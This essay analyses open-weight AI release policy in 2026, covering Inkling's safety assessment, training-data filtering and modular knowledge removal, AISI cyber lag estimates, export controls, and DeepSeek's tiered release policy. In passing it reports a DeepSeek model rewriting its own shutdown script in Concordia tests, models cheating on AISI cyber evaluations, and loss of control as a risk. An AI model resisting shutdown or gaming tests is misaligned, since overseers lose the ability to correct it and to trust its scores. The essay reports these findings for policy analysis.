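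Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its Inkling model on 15 July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published on 31 July, describes a three-part assessment. The company tested the model internally for dangerous knowledge, practical ability and ordinary misuse. Four outside organisations also tested it before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The third part was a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities, for which the company credits OpenAI's framework.

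Inkling's internal results were similar to those of other open models, and Thinking Machines concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. Its general abilities fit that conclusion. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares it with five open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, and three closed ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Inkling scored 77.6%, against 80.6% for DeepSeek's model and 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The card gives only conclusions for weapons and cyberattacks, without scores, and the safety scores it does include mostly concern refusals, which fine-tuning can undo.

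Both companies relied mainly on marginal risk, measured chiefly against other open models. The limit therefore rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, despite NTIA's warning that one unsafe model does not justify another. Inkling's baseline even included Kimi K2.5, one of the models that had supplied its training data.

Thinking Machines partly recognised the problem, calling a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It proposed a second test of whether the ecosystem is ready. Organisations should be able to patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and researchers should have built defensive tools with capable models. To prepare them, a developer would release the model in stages, offering hosted fine-tuning after ordinary API access and before publication. Like Seger and colleagues, the company thinks a model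 held back today could become safe enough to publish as defences improve.

The company has not yet said how to measure readiness, or what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. It based its decision about Inkling mainly on a comparison with existing open models, so the readiness test is still mostly a plan for stronger models.

### Taking the dangerous knowledge out

If developers could remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest, they could publish very capable models without crossing a line like CBRN-3. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half before training. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cuts.

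A more thorough filter did better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier, which could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

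The filtered models did no worse on general knowledge and common sense. On a test of biology relevant to biological threats, they scored near chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also withstood attempts to restore this knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, which developers had added after training, could withstand less than a tenth as much.

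O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, since a research team had spent over $200,000 making the fairly harmless dataset and tests used in the study. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no combination of defences stopped every attack. The test measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the models were far smaller and weaker than any near the frontier.

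Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, which is a problem for a developer that wants to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model from which knowledge of individual subjects could be removed. They added a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology, most or all of the changes were made to its virology neurons, and the general ones were often frozen. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards removed most of what the model had learned from the virology texts.

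In the first experiment, a 26-million-parameter model learned from children's stories on 48 topics and could forget a chosen topic almost as if it had never seen that topic. An 800-million-parameter model then learned from general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as filtering, general performance held up, and retraining on harmful data recovered little of the removed knowledge. The last experiments repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method worked about as well as filtering at every size, and at the larger sizes the model without its virology module fell further behind a model trained on everything.

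A developer could in principle publish such a model without its sensitive modules and keep the full version on its own servers. But the encouraging trend with size is relative, and Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the bigger models were better at the subjects whose modules had been removed. A capability threshold concerns absolute ability, so a large model could still exceed it without its virology module.

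Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that nobody has tried the method at frontier scale, and that the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can complete a task. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Thinking Machines raises the related worry that a model that reasons well could work out what the filter removed. Filtering looks harder for cybersecurity than for rare facts about biological viruses, because attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it.

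### Tiers without numbers

Until such methods mature, developers need rules for models that are too risky to publish outright but useful to researchers. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank handles medical data, and give others structured access. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

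Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure. *Beyond the Binary* understandably gives no numbers for the boundaries between tiers, but setting them is the hardest part. It also shows why a single company's boundary is not enough. While Anthropic was putting extra protections on Opus 4, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on an index of general ability. This shows that Anthropic's caution did little to constrain other developers, though not that R1 was equally dangerous, because the index did not measure help with weapons.

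### How long a closed model's lead lasts

Keeping a dangerous model closed delays public access to its capabilities until someone releases an equally capable open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated this delay for cyberattack capabilities in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model in the paper was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models from February, a lag of four months. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. Open models from most of 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

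Five months later a closed model made another large advance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

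The dates below add the lag of four to seven months to these results. AISI measures this lag from one model's release to another's. GPT-6.2 Astra was released before AISI published its result, so the second row starts a little late. The first row starts from the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra (Mathrubhumi, 2026), though public access came later.

| Starting point | Four months later | Seven months later |
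|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026: OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra | 3 January 2027 | 3 April 2027 |
| 1 December 2026: AISI publishes the GPT-6.2 Astra result | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

This calculation is not a forecast. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat even the large advances that closed models made in April 2026, and Zero Energy is a harder test than the ones behind the estimate. The seven-month figure is probably more relevant because it comes from a simulated network, but AISI considers it weaker evidence than the four-month figure. On that network, another leading open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter. AISI also found models cheating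 in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes any single score harder to interpret.

The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing without safeguards would be realistic for an open model of the same ability.

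## Enforcing a limit: the dispute and the release rules of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model it planned to publish with open weights. Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a website that users see), based on blind tests by developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let a company publish a model this capable.

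A model's skill at building websites is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint US–UK government analysis that rated the top Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones at cyberattacks. But the same analysis found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

In Washington the debate was mostly about where the model came from. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and some officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) saw the fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.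 A ban by country of origin is not a capability threshold, since it would cover a weak Chinese model but not a dangerous American one.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, backed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Anthropic had not signed by Monday 27 July, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

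The letter made the familiar case that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also asserted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. It called for governments to address distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, control and distillation, and about competition in at least some uses. But he thought its claims about safeguards and defenders were at least as likely to be wrong as right. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials,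 while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. Open weights are irrelevant to that worry, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army. His second worry was that powerful models would be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might add to these risks. But a ban on business use would miss the attackers he was worried about, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

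He proposed tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. He welcomed recent industry proposals that would apply such tests to models from any country and exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

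Amodei did not define "sufficiently capable", say who would run the tests, or explain what should happen to a model that fails. His scheme needs one limit for the capability level at which testing becomes compulsory and another for the test result that counts as failure. If developers may not publish a model that fails, the scheme would ban some open-weight models, though not open weights as a category. If failure has no consequences, developers and governments would learn something about the danger, but nobody would have to act on it.

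Applying the same tests to open and closed models is also difficult, because developers can keep classifiers in place only on models they host. Anthropic's 2024 post required open models to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Amodei's newer position is more open-minded but less definite, since it leaves testing to determine whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

### Copies and borders

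Moonshot uploaded K3's full weights a day ahead of schedule, on the day Amodei's post appeared. Until then, American officials had been arguing about a model the public could not download. After the upload, they could still influence how people used their copies, but they had no way to recall them.

A government can restrict a hosted model much more easily than an open-weight one. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

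The US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. A January 2025 rule would have required licences worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. Congress could require American developers to test their models, and perhaps require American websites to refuse untested ones, but a foreign developer could still publish weights on a foreign server.

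That leaves the stages before publication. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and Amodei prefers to control chips, because a developer without enough of them cannot train a frontier model. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's. But chip controls are a blunt way to enforce a capability threshold, since they slow down harmless models as well as dangerous ones. They also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights. Cheung and Wang describe open release as a way to make up for scarce hardware, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them.

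Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States must make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global ecosystem to China. Good American models could win over hospitals and software companies that now build on Chinese ones, but they would do little to stop an attacker, who can download whichever capable model has the weakest protections.

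Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thought the Party might agree to testing for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too.

### What Beijing might do

Webster thinks the Chinese government can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as settling the matter. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

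China has strong reasons to allow open release for now. Chinese models have spread across Africa and Latin America, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Government offices, banks and the military can run an open model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. A senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has that power, but it also has better models. This is a fair point about China's own security, but it is less reassuring about an attack that needs only one copy of a model.

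There are signs of a shift toward restricting releases. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would register basic models with the authorities, put frontier models through security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This capability threshold is much like the one Anthropic proposed in 2024. Read literally, though, the part about vulnerabilities would forbid publication of almost any good coding model.

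Cheung and Wang begin by describing Beijing as "converging" on tiers of this kind, but they conclude more cautiously that the idea is still under discussion among legal scholars and in Party media and has not reached legislation. Their best evidence of official interest is a July Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the theft and leakage of AI technology, so they may have been as concerned with keeping China's inventions at home as with misuse.

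Webster doubts that the government fears dissidents with open models, since it already watches the platforms they would need to reach other people. He thinks a serious cyberattack could change its mind, especially if people blamed a Chinese model, and so could a demonstration that a model helped create a new pathogen. Even then, officials might demand filtered training data or other safeguards and let publication continue. They may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give them time to block the Chinese models that follow about six months later, provided someone notices the danger by then.

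### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The first formal limits came from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, which on 3 December published a 12-page summary of its internal policy for deciding which models to publish. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but it will now assess publishing a model's weights separately from releasing the model through its website and API, so it may find a model safe enough to host but not to publish.

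For each risk area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (Liu 刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

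DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the filters it uses on its own servers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. Testing without filters is still less stringent than OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, which included fine-tuning the model for harmful use.

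DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. The model's overall ranking does not affect its tier, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at one dangerous thing.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
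|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

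A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. Under the L3 rule, the company may publish even a model that matches the world's best if the analysis finds that the remaining risk is far enough below that line. For L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer protections that still work after publication, according to Cheng (程, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Staff must also record the severity and likelihood of each harm, their uncertainty, and what the release adds both by itself and cumulatively.

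If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix (凤凰网) in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). After publication, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and research and take feedback.

### A limit that moves with the market

Suppose that in cyberattacks the strongest open model scores 60, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's candidate scores 70. The candidate is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Then another company publishes an open model that scores 75. DeepSeek's candidate would help an attacker exactly as much as before, but it drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after the standard assessment.

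The upper boundary moves too. A candidate that scores 80 is in L3 today, but if a new closed model reaches 90, the same candidate falls to L2 and no longer has to show a documented safety margin. A model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably be in L3 now, but in a year it might not be, even if computer networks are no safer. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so real decisions should be less mechanical.

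The lower boundary is based on marginal risk. If anyone can download a model that scores 75, withholding one that scores 70 protects almost nobody and deprives people of its use. But if serious danger begins at 65, publishing the first model was a mistake, and the tier system makes it easier for DeepSeek to release a second dangerous one. That model then becomes part of the baseline for other companies, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did for Thinking Machines.

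The red lines could stop this drift, because they need not move when a competitor publishes something. They appear to draw on outside work, since the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. An L1 model is covered only by the general rule against releases with unacceptable risk and by the record of cumulative risk. The tiers therefore mostly determine how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and on their own they shift with what competitors release. Whether the policy limits risk depends on where the red lines are and how strictly the company applies them.

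Outsiders will find that difficult to check. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of those that manage releases, which should help, but managers and product staff still sit on the committee that gives approval. Each model card will summarise the test results and the reasons for publication, but according to ChinaTechNews, the company has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for top-tier models. Liu doubts more generally whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek did commission the Concordia evaluation, which produced an unflattering result, so it has shown some willingness to accept outside scrutiny.

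### Two dissents

The engineer Jake Gold would abolish the limit. His *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, with internal and research models exempt. Anthropic would have to release Fable's weights on launch day, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Gold wrote the letter on 12 September, the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. Gold expects any such rule to end in regulatory capture, because only the leading companies know enough to help write it and every incident adds requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford.

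Gold wants to slow frontier AI down and thinks his law would do it. He does not explain how, but presumably companies would spend less on models that competitors could copy at once. A company could get around the law by keeping its best model for internal use or selling it to a few chosen customers, much as Anthropic first restricted Mythos to organisations it trusted, although Gold claims that there is nothing in the law "to game or dodge". His letter also contains no answer to the biological and cyber risks. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, his law would let the company choose between publishing it and keeping it from the public altogether.

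The other objection is that a publication limit addresses the wrong models. danielms fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain them (*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, 2026). danielms argues that open models are not capable enough to start this and that smaller companies lack the computing power to use them for it. In this view, the frontier companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research and the gap is probably widening, so the urgent task is to stop frontier development by law, which doesn't require a ban on open weights. The author discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models.

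This argument exposes a gap in every proposal based on release, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it. It is less persuasive as a reason not to restrict open models, because it concerns loss of control, while much of the case for a limit rests on people using models as weapons, which does not require self-improvement. And if a law did halt frontier development, open developers could use the pause to catch up with the last models built before it, so governments would soon have to decide whether to let them publish their models.
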